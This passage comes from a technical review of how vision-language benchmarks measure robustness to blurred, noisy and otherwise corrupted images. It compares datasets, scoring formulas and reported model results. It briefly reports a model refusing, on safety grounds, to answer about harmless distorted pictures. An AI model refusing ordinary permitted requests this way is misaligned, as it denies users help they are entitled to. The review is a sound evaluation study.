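The 100% figure may count only the two typo tests. That would fit the paper's definition of robustness, which mentions only text. It would also fit the remark that the August version of GPT-4o had a lower win rate than the May version on every dimension except bias, because the August version trails when only the typo tests are counted but ties once Unicorn and Bingo are included. The claim in the introduction, however, fits the results on Unicorn. The May version is therefore either the most robust model in VHELM or a middling one, depending on whether robustness means coping with typos or with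 unusual images.

The discussion of Bingo has a similar problem. VHELM says that Bingo confirms the "dominant position" of the August GPT-4o, but its own table ranks that model fifth, behind GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus.

It is also unclear which Unicorn images the models saw. The researchers list both OODCV-VQA and Sketchy-VQA in their table of datasets and mention sketches when discussing the results. But their appendix says they used only OODCV-VQA, then gives a question about a sketch as the example. The detailed results contain only one Unicorn score per model, so they don't show which sets were used. It seems more likely that the researchers used both, because the appendix contains other copying errors. Its entry for Hateful Memes lists the subsets of a different dataset, and its entry for Flickr30k repeats the description of Unicorn. If the appendix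 is right about OODCV-VQA, VHELM's robustness score involves no sketches.

### Photographs taken by blind people

The VHELM photographs most likely to be degraded come from VizWiz. Blind people took these pictures and recorded a spoken question about each, and crowdworkers supplied ten answers per question. In VHELM's example, the question is "What is the expiration date?" and the answer is "January 23, 2013".

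Someone who cannot see the screen can't easily check the focus, the lighting or whether the date is in the frame, so some of the pictures are presumably blurred, dark or badly framed. These faults come from real use, whereas ImageNet-C adds blur by algorithm. However, there is no sharp copy of the same picture for comparison.

VizWiz was part of VHELM before the suite had any robustness tests. The first version, from May 2024, tested six models on only three datasets (VQAv2, VizWiz and the exam questions of MMMU). In *The First Steps to Holistic Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues reported that all six scored notably lower on VizWiz than on VQAv2, and suggested that questions from visually impaired people might be unusually difficult. The photographs are an equally plausible cause.

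The later results show the same gap. The 19 models that could handle the VQAv2 format averaged 78.1% on VQAv2 and 66.1% on VizWiz. This 12-point difference is more than twice the average loss from typos, but we can't attribute it to poor photographs alone, because the questions differ as well. Reading a date off a package is harder than saying where a horse is, even when the picture is sharp. The gap also varies widely between models. Claude 3 Opus scored about 30 points lower on VizWiz than on VQAv2, and GPT-4o mini scored just over one point lower, while one of the PaliGemma models scored slightly higher on VizWiz.

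The two PaliGemma models scored highest on VizWiz but close to the bottom on Unicorn. One takes images 224 pixels wide and the other 448, yet they scored 82.5% and 82.2% on VizWiz. If most questions had depended on fine detail, the model with a quarter of the pixels should have done worse. PaliGemma may also have learnt from similar questions in training, and giving short answers helps under exact match. High scores on VizWiz are therefore not clear evidence that a model copes well with blur.

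An evaluator could turn VizWiz into a corruption test by labeling the quality of each photograph and comparing a model's accuracy on sharp and blurred pictures paired with similar questions. But VHELM reports only one VizWiz score per model. It also reports only one score per model for RealWorldQA, a dataset in the reasoning dimension that includes pictures taken from vehicles, some of which may show rain or motion blur.

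### The leaderboard since 2024

The researchers intended VHELM to be a "living benchmark" to which they would keep adding datasets and models. The scores in their paper come from version 2.0.1 of the leaderboard. Documentation from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which runs the HELM project, suggests that the design has changed little since. *VHELM (Vision-Language Models)* lists the same nine dimensions, and *Reproducing Leaderboards* gives one configuration for version 2.0.0 and all later versions, again with 1,000 items per test.

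The software's release notes for versions 0.5.2 to 0.5.7, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*, also don't mention blur or noise. The developers added three datasets to VHELM in that period (RealWorldQA, FairFace and the exam collection EXAMS-V), all of which appear in the paper. One later entry reads only "Improvements to VHELM" and gives no details. The developers also added support for newer models, including Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, though this does not show that the VHELM leaderboard has scores for them. The software had reached version 0.5.16 by April 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *crfm-helm 0.5.16* (2026), so the tests may have changed since version 0.5.7.

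An official test on corrupted photographs now seems unlikely. HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, and under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* the leaderboards will receive no new evaluations. Volunteers still maintain the code and accept notable new datasets, so an outsider could propose a blurred copy of VQAv2 or run one privately. But Stanford CRFM also warns that developers may withdraw older models, after which nobody could test them on blurred photographs and compare the results with their 2024 scores.

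## Suites that corrupt the images themselves

Two suites from 2025 corrupt images and report the results alongside those for dimensions such as safety and privacy. In *MMDT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that seven models lost an average of 13 points of accuracy on blurred, noisy or pixelated photographs. In *REVAL*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found almost no average loss across 26 models, 11 of which scored slightly higher on the corrupted images than on the clean ones.

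Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the researchers chose their images and questions, because GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had very different results on the two tests.

### MMDT: zoom blur, noise and pixelation

MMDT (Multimodal DecodingTrust) extends the approach of DecodingTrust to models that handle images. Its six dimensions are safety, hallucination, fairness, privacy, adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution robustness. Dan Hendrycks co-wrote both MMDT and the ImageNet-C paper.

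The suite tests both models that read images and models that generate them from written prompts, but it gives corrupted images only to the first kind. An image generator has no input picture to blur, so Xu and colleagues tested its OOD robustness with 800 prompts rewritten in Shakespearean English or other rare wording. In one example, "a horse below a car" becomes "Beneath a chariot, a steed doth dwell." A generator that draws a chariot has followed this prompt, though an automatic check for a car would presumably mark the image wrong. The paper reports these scores under the same heading as the results for corrupted photographs, but they measure how generators handle unusual wording and are not evidence about blur.

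To test image-reading models on unfamiliar pictures, Xu and colleagues altered photographs from the training set of COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They reasoned that such models have trained on so much of the web that truly new pictures are hard to find. They altered the photographs in six ways. Three are corruptions from ImageNet-C (zoom blur, Gaussian noise and pixelation), all at severity 3 of 5. For the other three, an image-editing model repainted the photographs as a Van Gogh, an oil painting or a watercolour. Unlike the sketches in MultiTrust and VHELM, every altered picture has an original, so the loss of accuracy can be measured directly.

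Each question requires a model to name an object, count objects, locate one object relative to another, or identify an attribute such as colour. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, judged most answers against a list of acceptable ones. For the position questions, a program looked for the words "left", "right", "above" and "below".

Xu and colleagues filtered their questions before testing, using three open models as surrogates (InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and a version of LLaVA). They kept questions that the surrogates answered correctly on the original photograph and wrongly on the altered one. This left 960 questions, 240 for each task. About half use corrupted photographs, with 40 questions for each combination of corruption and task.

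The table gives accuracy in per cent on the corruption half, averaged over the four tasks. The last three columns show how many points accuracy fell under each corruption.

| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Zoom blur | Gaussian noise | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 50.6 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 59.2 | 41.9 | 26.2 | 11.3 | 14.4 |
| InternVL2 | 58.5 | 37.7 | 24.4 | 12.5 | 25.6 |
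| CogVLM | 56.7 | 50.8 | 12.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4V | 50.8 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| LLaVA | 49.4 | 39.2 | 14.4 | 5.6 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.3 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Average | 54.8 | 41.5 | 21.0 | 5.9 | 12.9 |

Zoom blur did the most damage to every model except InternVL2. Gaussian noise did the least damage to all seven models and did not lower GPT-4o's score. Each score used to calculate these losses is based on 160 questions and has a standard error of about four points, so the gap between 21 and 6 is meaningful, but small differences between models are not.

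CogVLM and GPT-4o reached almost the same accuracy on corrupted photographs, but CogVLM's accuracy dropped only half as much as GPT-4o's. Xu and colleagues name GPT-4o as the most robust model overall and call CogVLM comparable. Which of the two is more robust depends on whether robustness means accuracy on corrupted photographs or the size of the drop.

They also report that counting suffered most. That is true in relative terms, since average accuracy on counting fell by almost half, from 32.5% to 18.0%. In percentage points, accuracy on naming objects fell further, from 74.0% to 57.7%. They attribute the drop in counting to small objects becoming harder to recognise in an altered picture. But if some of those objects disappear altogether, nobody could count them, and the picture is no longer a fair test. Human scores on the same pictures would show how often this happens.

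GPT-4V got none of the counting questions right under zoom blur, which Xu and colleagues attribute to refusals. A refusal gets the same score as a wrong number. Gemini 1.5 Pro also scored zero, though other models refused much less often than GPT-4V.

The painted styles lowered the seven models' scores by 9.2 points on average, compared with 13.3 points for the corruptions. But the Van Gogh style lowered them by 14.6 points, more than pixelation or noise did. The specific alteration seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a corruption or a style.

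### How much of MMDT's drop comes from selection

A model that loses 13 points on these questions wouldn't necessarily lose 13 points on ordinary photographs. A surrogate that flipped from right to wrong on a question loses all credit for it by construction. Other models probably share some of the surrogate's weaknesses, so they should also find the chosen questions harder than average.

Xu and colleagues also report how the three surrogates did before any selection, and these figures are arguably more useful:

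| Surrogate | Clean accuracy (%) | Zoom blur | Gaussian noise | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 47.4 | 9.6 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| LLaVA (Mistral) | 46.0 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 30.6 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

The average loss was about 4 points, less than a third of what the seven tested models lost on the selected questions. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different models. Zoom blur was the worst of the three corruptions and noise the mildest in both sets of results, so their order is more trustworthy than the size of the losses.

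The selection may also have included questions that have little to do with corruption. The surrogates got only about 5% to 10% of the counting questions right on clean photographs. Some of these right answers must have been lucky guesses, and a lucky guess on the clean photograph followed by a wrong one on the blurred version looks the same as damage from blur. The tested models' results suggest that this happened, since GPT-4V answered only 18% of the selected counting questions correctly on the clean photographs, even though surrogates had got them right.

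Using COCO, on the other hand, could make the drop in scores look larger than it would on new photographs. COCO's training photographs are often used to train multimodal models, so some models may have been trained on the clean versions, which would inflate their clean scores.

### REVAL: eleven corruptions of synthetic pictures

REVAL has 144,411 questions on 11 topics, grouped under truthfulness, robustness, ethics, safety and privacy. The robustness topics are adversarial images, misleading words printed on an image (a "typographic attack") and image corruption. *REVAL* lists image corruption among its additions to MultiTrust. Its comparison of earlier benchmarks also marks Unicorn, one of VHELM's robustness datasets, as having no image corruption. The first author of *REVAL*, Jie Zhang, is not the Zhang of MultiTrust.

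The corrupted images come from an earlier benchmark, *Dysca* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which also has Jie Zhang as first author. A program combines a subject, an attribute, a background and an artistic style into a prompt, and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produces a picture from it. The program then writes questions about the picture, using the prompt to determine the correct answers. For example, one prompt describes a purple bus in a snowy landscape in the style of a comic. One question about the resulting picture is what object it shows, with a bus, a frisbee, a basketball and a laptop as the options.

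This method produces pictures that no model has seen in training, and it makes the answers hard to guess from the question alone. When the researchers withheld the images, every model scored about 35 out of 100, close to chance. This matters for a corruption test because a model can guess the word on a blurred stop sign but needs the image to tell that a bus is purple.

For the corrupted version of the test, the researchers used 11 corruption methods from MMCBench, an earlier benchmark of multimodal models on corrupted images. They left out the hardest methods because people could no longer judge the style and content of the pictures. This keeps the questions answerable but makes the test milder, and models may differ most near the limit of what people can make out.

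*Dysca* also removed questions that the six best models got wrong. It reports that nearly all of these were faulty, for example because the image generator had drawn the wrong thing. Altogether, the cleaning removed almost 40% of the material. In a manual check of about 7,700 of the remaining images, 2.2% were still wrong or misleading.

A model's score is the average of its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, its accuracy on true-or-false questions, and the similarity between its description of a picture and the prompt that produced the picture. The table shows the clean scores of nine of the 26 models and how many points each alteration changed them by.

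| Model | Clean score | Corruption | Adversarial images | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V-9B | 82.1 | −0.1 | −1.4 | −30.0 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 79.1 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −12.8 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 78.8 | −1.3 | −3.3 | −18.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8 | −0.7 | −1.9 | −16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | −0.2 | −2.2 | −19.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 74.1 | −1.2 | −4.3 | −1.2 |
| InternLM-XComposer | 71.4 | +0.7 | −41.1 | −6.7 |
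| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.3 | +0.4 | −1.7 | −4.0 |
| BLIP-2 OPT-7B | 39.6 | +1.6 | −7.8 | −0.7 |

Corruption changed the scores of eight of the 26 models by more than one point, so both papers slightly overstate the models' stability when they say that every score changed by less than 1%. The gains and losses almost cancel out, and the average change is −0.03. *REVAL* concludes that image corruption matters little compared with adversarial images and misleading text. Across all dimensions, it finds models strong on perception and on avoiding toxic content, and weak on adversarial inputs, privacy and moral reasoning.

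Eight of the nine models with clean scores above 70 did slightly worse on corrupted images, and the nine lost 0.6 points on average. The 17 weaker models gained 0.3 points on average, so the changes nearly cancel in the overall average. Some of the weaker models barely use the image. BLIP-2 OPT-7B scored 39.6 with clean images and 35.2 with no image at all, so corrupting the images could lower its score very little.

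GPT-4o more than doubled its score when it could see the picture, so its tiny loss on corrupted images needs another explanation. The questions may be too easy, since a bus is easy to tell from a frisbee even in a poor picture. Blur is much more likely to affect reading text, but that is only one of the 20 tasks. A 20-point drop in accuracy on that task alone would lower the average across tasks by just one point.

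REVAL points to resolution instead, saying that models are less sensitive to corruption when the original image is larger. The pictures are 1,024 pixels wide and high. A plausible mechanism is that many multimodal models shrink a large picture before encoding it, which averages neighbouring pixels and cancels out much of the random noise. Shrinking would do less to remove zoom blur, which smears objects over a distance that grows with the size of the picture. This would also fit MMDT's results, in which noise did the least harm and zoom blur usually did the most.

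It is unclear how far results on synthetic pictures carry over to photographs. Dysca compares its ranking of models on clean images with the rankings from three benchmarks that don't use synthetic images. The rank correlations were 0.90 for OCRBench, 0.70 for MMBench and 0.46 for SeedBench-2, and the last rose to 0.64 with only Dysca's realistic pictures. These figures are reasonably encouraging for clean images, but they don't show that a model that copes with noisy synthetic pictures would also cope with noisy photographs.

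The corruption scores in REVAL and Dysca match to the second decimal place, even though REVAL lists 28,217 questions on corrupted images and Dysca about 156,000. The scores presumably come from the same run, so REVAL does not independently confirm Dysca's finding. mPLUG-Owl2 also has exactly the same score, 72.85, on corrupted images and on images with misleading text. This may be a coincidence, but it could be a copying error, and REVAL relies on that figure when it calls mPLUG-Owl2 the most robust model against typographic attacks.

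### Opposite results for the same models

Both suites tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, though perhaps not the same versions. The table shows how many points each model lost in each suite.

| Model | Corruption, MMDT | Adversarial images, MMDT | Corruption, REVAL | Adversarial images, REVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

Adversarial images cause similar losses in MMDT and REVAL, but the losses from corruption differ by a factor of at least 14. As a result, corruption looks much more harmful than adversarial images in MMDT and somewhat less harmful in REVAL.

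Xu and colleagues wanted a challenging benchmark and looked for questions that other models had already answered wrongly on altered pictures, whereas the Dysca researchers wanted a clean one and dropped the hardest corruptions and the questions that strong models got wrong. Both choices were sensible, but neither suite provides a good estimate of how much accuracy a model loses on an ordinary blurred photograph. The best figure in these papers is probably the 2 to 7 points that MMDT's surrogate models lost before question selection. It comes from real photographs corrupted at medium severity, but only from three open models that developers have long since replaced.

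As in MultiTrust, the harm from adversarial images depends on which model the attacker used to compute the perturbation. Dysca computed its attack on InstructBLIP, which uses the vision encoder EVA-CLIP ViT-G. Of the 12 models with that encoder, 11 lost between 7 and 41 points, and the other, MiniGPT-v2, lost 1.8. The 14 models without that encoder lost between 1.4 and 4.3 points.

MMDT shows the same effect. Six of the seven models in its OOD test changed by less than 3 points on adversarial images, and two of those six improved. The seventh, LLaVA, lost 19.3 points. Most of its errors came from images computed on a related model, the Mistral version of LLaVA, and its accuracy on those images was 38.3%. So the claim that attacks are worse than corruption holds for models that resemble the attacked one, but in MMDT it fails for most of the others.

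These results also give some evidence about how much of the drop MultiTrust measured under attack would have occurred with any noise of similar strength, which MultiTrust left open. InternLM-XComposer lost 41.1 points on Dysca's adversarial images and gained 0.7 on its corrupted ones. Dysca lacks a proper control too, because its corruptions were not matched to the attack in strength. Still, the difference is so large that the design of the attack must account for most of the drop, at least for models that share the attacked encoder.

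### The suites side by side

| Suite | Image corruptions | Corrupted images and questions | Models | Measure | Result | Other tests called robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMDT | Zoom blur, Gaussian noise and pixelation, at severity 3 of 5 | COCO photographs; about 480 questions on objects, number, position and attributes | 7 | Accuracy, mostly judged by a language model | Average loss of 13.3 points | Painted styles; adversarial images; reworded prompts for image generators |
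| REVAL | 11 types, without the hardest | Synthetic pictures; 28,217 questions on 20 perception tasks | 26 | Accuracy and text similarity | Average change close to zero | Adversarial images; misleading printed text |
| MultiTrust | None | – | 21, later 30 | – | – | Stylised and sensor images; adversarial images; altered text |
| VHELM | None | – | 22 | – | – | Typos; sketches and other unusual images |

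Even the suites that corrupt images use few corruptions. MMDT uses three of ImageNet-C's 75 versions of each picture. It has no fog, low light or JPEG compression, which is probably the most common damage to pictures on the web. REVAL has 11 types of corruption, but it includes only one corrupted version of each picture, and its main results combine all the types into one score per model.

Cost is the likely reason. If a suite asked 2,000 questions about each of the 75 versions, each model would have to give 150,000 answers, more than all of REVAL requires, and questions on safety and privacy would add to that total. An ImageNet classifier can label that many images with little computation, but a multimodal model has to generate text for each one, sometimes through a paid service and with a second model to grade the answer.

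With so few types of corruption, the choice of type can decide the result. GPT-4o would have appeared perfectly robust if Xu and colleagues had used only Gaussian noise, but it lost 21 points on zoom blur. It also scored higher than CogVLM on noisy photographs but slightly lower on zoom blur and pixelation. These gaps are small enough to be chance, but a suite with only one corruption could not have shown the change in order at all.

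The table also shows how loosely the suites use the word "robustness". A painting of a bus belongs to OOD robustness in MMDT and to robustness in MultiTrust. In REVAL, paintings and other styles are part of the clean test of perception. Dysca measures their effect separately as the variance of a model's scores $S_i$ across its 51 styles, where $\bar{S}$ is the average score:

$$SC = \frac{1}{51}\sum_{i=1}^{51}\big(S_i-\bar{S}\big)^2$$

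The variances range from 0.8 for GLM-4V to 8.5 for one version of BLIP-2 (standard deviations of about 0.9 and 2.9 points). By this measure, style makes little difference to most models. Style does not count toward REVAL's robustness score.

Suites also classify misleading text in images differently. REVAL treats it as a robustness problem, and it lowered the score of GLM-4V, the best model on corrupted images, by 30 points. MMDT tests contradictory and misleading text in images under hallucination.

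Safety researchers use "robustness" more broadly still. In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) criticize existing safety benchmarks for hindering "comprehensive robustness evaluation". Their benchmark classifies harmful requests by scenario, severity and how well the text or image hides the intent, and they used it to test 17 models' responses. A model could do well on this test and still misread blurred images.

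MMDT and REVAL both apply their corruptions to questions about what a picture shows, and neither describes using them in its tests of other dimensions. The tests of bias, privacy and safety use different images. Like VHELM, REVAL includes some photographs taken by blind people. REVAL uses them for privacy questions, but the researchers hand-picked high-quality pictures so that every model could recognise the private information.

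## How accuracy on corrupted images becomes a robustness score

Whether GPT-4o or CogVLM counts as the more robust model in MMDT depends on the formula, and benchmarks use at least four.

### Four scores and an example

Let $A$ be a model's accuracy on clean images, $A_c$ its accuracy on corrupted copies of the same images, and $g$ the accuracy of random guessing. For each of $N$ questions, let $a_i$ be the model's answer on the clean image and $a_i^c$ its answer on the corrupted one. The four scores are:

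$$R_{abs}=A_c \qquad R_{rel}=\frac{A_c}{A} \qquad R_{ch}=\frac{A_c-g}{A-g} \qquad C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[a_i^c=a_i\big]$$

Absolute robustness, $R_{abs}$, is accuracy on the corrupted images. Relative robustness, $R_{rel}$, is the share of a model's accuracy on clean images that it keeps on corrupted ones, and $R_{ch}$ is the same share after subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing. Consistency, $C$, is how often the model gives the same answer to the clean and corrupted versions of an image, right or wrong.

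*ChEF* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation framework for multimodal models, uses the chance-corrected score for multiple-choice questions. It puts chance accuracy at 27.6% for MMBench, a broad test of perception and reasoning, and 35.8% for ScienceQA's science questions, so an evaluator can't assume 25% for every benchmark.

Suppose every question has four options. Model P answers 80% of them correctly on clean images and 68% on corrupted ones, while model Q answers 60% and 57% correctly. A third model ignores the image and guesses at random.

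| Score | P | Q | Random guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| Absolute robustness | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Relative robustness | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Relative robustness above chance | 78% | 91% | Undefined (0/0) |
| Consistency | At most 88% | At most 97% | About 25% |

P scores higher on absolute robustness and Q on relative robustness, with or without the correction for chance. P is still the better choice for someone who needs an app to read blurred signs, because it gets 11 more right in every hundred. The relative score is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how much blur affects a model.

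The two accuracies set only an upper limit on consistency. Q's accuracy can't fall from 60% to 57% unless at least three answers in a hundred change, so at most 97% stay the same. But Q could also lose 20 right answers and correct 17 wrong ones, and then at most 63% would stay the same.

A model that guesses at random keeps 100% of its accuracy on corrupted images because its accuracy was already at chance on clean ones. Checking whether its answers stay the same after corruption would reveal the guessing, but a model that always picked option A would score 100% on this consistency measure too.

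### Strong models, weak models and steady errors

Model P leads on corrupted images only because it was 20 points ahead on clean ones. A suite that reports only absolute accuracy therefore partly measures general ability, which its other tests already cover.

Reporting only the drop in accuracy can reward weak models. Results in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrate this. The paper's benchmark, Bench-C, has 849 multiple-choice questions, chosen partly because three small models often changed their answers when the images were corrupted. Sui and colleagues tested 13 models with 19 types of corruption at five severities. The table shows five of these models. The last two columns follow from the published accuracies, and the final one assumes that guessing would score 25%.

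| Model | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | Points lost | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7 | 55.2 | 11.5 | 83% | 72% |
| Kimi-VL | 63.0 | 53.4 | 9.6 | 85% | 75% |
| SAIL-VL-1.6 | 58.0 | 51.7 | 6.3 | 89% | 81% |
| Falcon2-VLM | 44.1 | 40.1 | 4.0 | 91% | 79% |
| Emu3-Chat | 35.2 | 31.1 | 4.1 | 88% | 60% |

Qwen2.5-VL was the most accurate of the 13 models on corrupted images and also lost the most points. Emu3-Chat had the second-smallest loss and the lowest accuracy.

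Sui and colleagues conclude that models with higher clean accuracy tend to be more fragile, perhaps because they rely on fine details that blur removes. That may be part of the explanation, but Emu3-Chat scored only about ten points above chance on clean images, so it had little accuracy to lose. Once chance is subtracted, the stronger models no longer appear more fragile. If chance is 25%, the six models that scored below 50% on clean images keep an average of 69% of their above-chance accuracy, and the seven stronger ones keep 74%. If chance is 20%, the two groups are about level.

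Random guessing is also a low bar, since a model can often find the answer from the question alone. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, therefore ran each model without any image as well. Writing $A_\varnothing$ for that accuracy, they define relative corruption error as the share of the image's benefit that a corruption destroys:

$$RCE=\frac{A-A_c}{A-A_\varnothing}$$

Subtracting RCE from 1 gives the chance-corrected score above, with $A_\varnothing$ in place of $g$. The substitution matters on MMBench, where the nine main models averaged about 88% with the image and just over 41% without it.

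The formula becomes unstable when a model hardly uses the image. On MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level exam questions, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with images and about 24% without them. It had the best average RCE of the nine models, at −6.8%. The negative score means that its accuracy rose on corrupted images, but only by about half a point, or fewer than three of the 532 questions. It came sixth on mean corruption error, which compares a model's errors on corrupted images with those of a reference model.

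A model close to chance can even get the highest robustness score. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MLLM-IC, which tests 34 capabilities under 40 types of corruption. The supplement gives results for 11 models on a reduced version with 50 questions per capability. MiniGPT-4's accuracy was 27.7% on clean images and 28.3% on corrupted ones, so its relative robustness was 102%, the highest of the 11. GPT-4o had the lowest, at 88%, although it was more than twice as accurate as MiniGPT-4 on the corrupted images.

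Consistency doesn't require reference answers, which makes it convenient for captions. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (2024), the paper behind MMCBench, measures it as the similarity between a model's captions for clean and corrupted images. However, a model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, for example if it calls a bus a truck both with and without blur.

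Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *R-Bench*, object to consistency for this reason, and to absolute accuracy because it can hide a strong model's decline. They tested 20 models and averaged absolute robustness with a score they call relative robustness. This score multiplies the score on the clean image by the similarity of the two answers, rather than taking a ratio. On a multiple-choice question, the product is 1 only if the model is right both times, so relative robustness can never exceed absolute accuracy. P could score up to 68% and Q at most 57%, so this measure probably ranks the generally stronger model first again.

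Sui and colleagues also use the probability a model assigns to each option. Their robustness alignment score mainly penalises a model when its confidence becomes a worse guide to whether its answer is right, with an extra penalty if it also becomes more confident. Falcon2-VLM lost the least accuracy of the 13 models, but mPLUG-Owl3 did best on this score. Computing the score requires the option probabilities, which providers of proprietary models often don't release.

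### How the choice of corruptions moves the score

$A_c$ is an average over the corruptions in the test, whichever formula an evaluator uses. Saxena and colleagues used 49 types of alteration, most of them at three severities, for a total of 133 versions of each image. On MMBench, glass blur at its lowest severity lowered the nine models' accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while the strongest reduction in brightness lowered it by 1.6, although the darkened picture looks much worse to a person. Resampling and geometric distortions such as elastic stretching caused the largest losses, up to 34 points.

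They suggest that such distortions scramble the local structure inside the patches a vision encoder processes, whereas darkening leaves it intact. This hypothesis fits the Bench-C results, where blur and elastic distortion also did the most harm and brightness changes did little. The conference version of *VLM-RobustBench* covers 15 models, including the proprietary GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same headline losses of about 8 and up to 34 points.

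Some of the 49 alterations are questionable as corruptions because they can change the right answer. Flipping a picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, and mirroring it lowered them by 6.9. Saxena and colleagues kept the questions and answers fixed, so a model that correctly reports the mirrored position of an object would be marked wrong. Inverting the colours, which lowered scores by 10.1 points, has the same problem for questions about colour.

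The results from MLLM-IC's reduced version also vary widely by type:

| Corruption group | Average of 11 models (%) | GPT-4o (%) | LLaVA-1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 65.0 | 70.5 | 66.6 |
| Geometric | 63.9 | 69.6 | 65.4 |
| Colour | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.9 |
| Weather | 61.9 | 66.8 | 63.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.5 | 63.0 | 64.6 |
| Shape | 59.3 | 60.7 | 62.2 |
| Noise | 58.0 | 63.9 | 60.2 |
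| Texture | 56.7 | 61.3 | 59.0 |
| Compression | 56.2 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| Blur | 55.1 | 53.6 | 58.1 |

GPT-4o keeps 99% of its clean accuracy under geometric changes and 76% under blur. It beats the much older LLaVA-1.5 on noise and weather but loses to it on blur, so either model could rank first depending on which corruptions a suite includes.

Geometric changes are the least harmful group in MLLM-IC, but Saxena and colleagues found them among the most harmful in VLM-RobustBench. This may be partly because the benchmarks define "geometric" differently. In MLLM-IC, the term covers changes that move every pixel by the same rule, such as rotation, and distortions of separate regions belong to the shape group, while VLM-RobustBench counts elastic stretching as geometric. The difference on compression is harder to explain. It is the second most harmful group in MLLM-IC but relatively harmless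 in VLM-RobustBench, possibly because Qiu and colleagues increased the severity of some corruptions in MLLM-IC to the limit of what people can recognise.

The main risk of testing only a few corruption types is missing the harmful ones. Depending on the model, between 5 and 13 of VLM-RobustBench's 133 versions reduce accuracy on MMBench by more than a tenth of its clean value. A suite that picked three versions at random would have a 73% to 89% chance of missing all of them, and the model would look robust. Researchers rarely pick at random, though. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) uses noise, blur and snow because they affect models more than other corruptions do, which makes models look worse than they would on an ordinary mix.

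Benchmarks devoted to corruption reduce the problem by testing more conditions. *CLEAR* (2026), for example, applies 16 types of corruption at three severities to six existing benchmarks. Where that many tests are impractical, a suite could at least report accuracy for each type separately, along with the worst result, so that readers can see whether an average of 60% hides a failure on blur.

*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) measures the percentage drop in performance from the lowest corruption severity to the highest, without using the clean image as a baseline. In VLM-RobustBench, glass blur did more harm at low severity than at high severity, so this formula would count its effect as an improvement.

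Algorithms generate nearly all of these corruptions. Li and colleagues also took new photographs under worse conditions, such as in poor light or with a moving camera, and found that interference with the scene or camera severely affected all 20 models. Qiu and colleagues compared their artificial motion blur with real blurred photographs, using a standard measure of distance between sets of images. The artificially blurred images were closer to the real blurred photographs (15.9) than sharp images were (22.9). They call the approximation faithful, which seems too strong given how much of the distance remains.

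### When the image is unreadable

Accuracy metrics count "I cannot make out the image" as a wrong answer. That is fair if people can still make out the image. But Li and colleagues set their highest level of corruption so that it can mislead human viewers, for instance about how many people are in a picture. At that level, refusing to answer may be the trustworthy response.

Suppose that 20 of 100 blurred signs are unreadable even to people, and that two models each read 64 of the other 80 correctly. The first model guesses on the 20 unreadable signs and gets five right, for an accuracy of 69%. The second declines to answer on those 20, so its accuracy is 64%. Accuracy ranks the first model higher, but if justified refusals counted as correct, the second would rank higher, with 84% to the first model's 69%.

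This problem arose when *Know What You do not Know* (2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on corrupted images. The paper counted refusals on badly distorted pictures as neither correct nor incorrect. Leaving refusals out of the score would give the cautious model in the example 80%, but a model could then raise its score by refusing every difficult question. Refusals can also be mistaken. Gemini refused eight times on safety grounds although none of the pictures was explicit, probably because it mistook the distortion for something else.

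*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) credits models for justified refusals. About half of the 2,079 questions in its benchmark, MM-AQA, are unanswerable, some because the image has been blurred, darkened or covered. The paper reports accuracy on the answerable questions separately from the share of unanswerable ones that a model declines, so a model that always guesses or always refuses can't do well on both.

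On the part built from exam questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined only 1.2% of the unanswerable questions by default, and GPT-5 declined 4.9%. A prompt that warned of consequences for wrong answers raised these figures to 41.7% and 37.2%, but lowered accuracy on the answerable questions by 1.0 point for Claude and 6.5 for GPT-5. When a second instance of Claude checked the first one's answers, the pair declined up to 92.1% of the unanswerable questions, but accuracy on the answerable ones fell to 39.0%.

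With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude correctly declined 43.3% of the questions made unanswerable by blurred, dark or covered images, compared with 78.5% of those made unanswerable by their wording. The first figure comes from only 60 questions and has a standard error of 6.4 points. The answerable half of the test apparently uses unaltered images, so a model would lose no points for refusing every question about a blurred image, even if the image was still readable.

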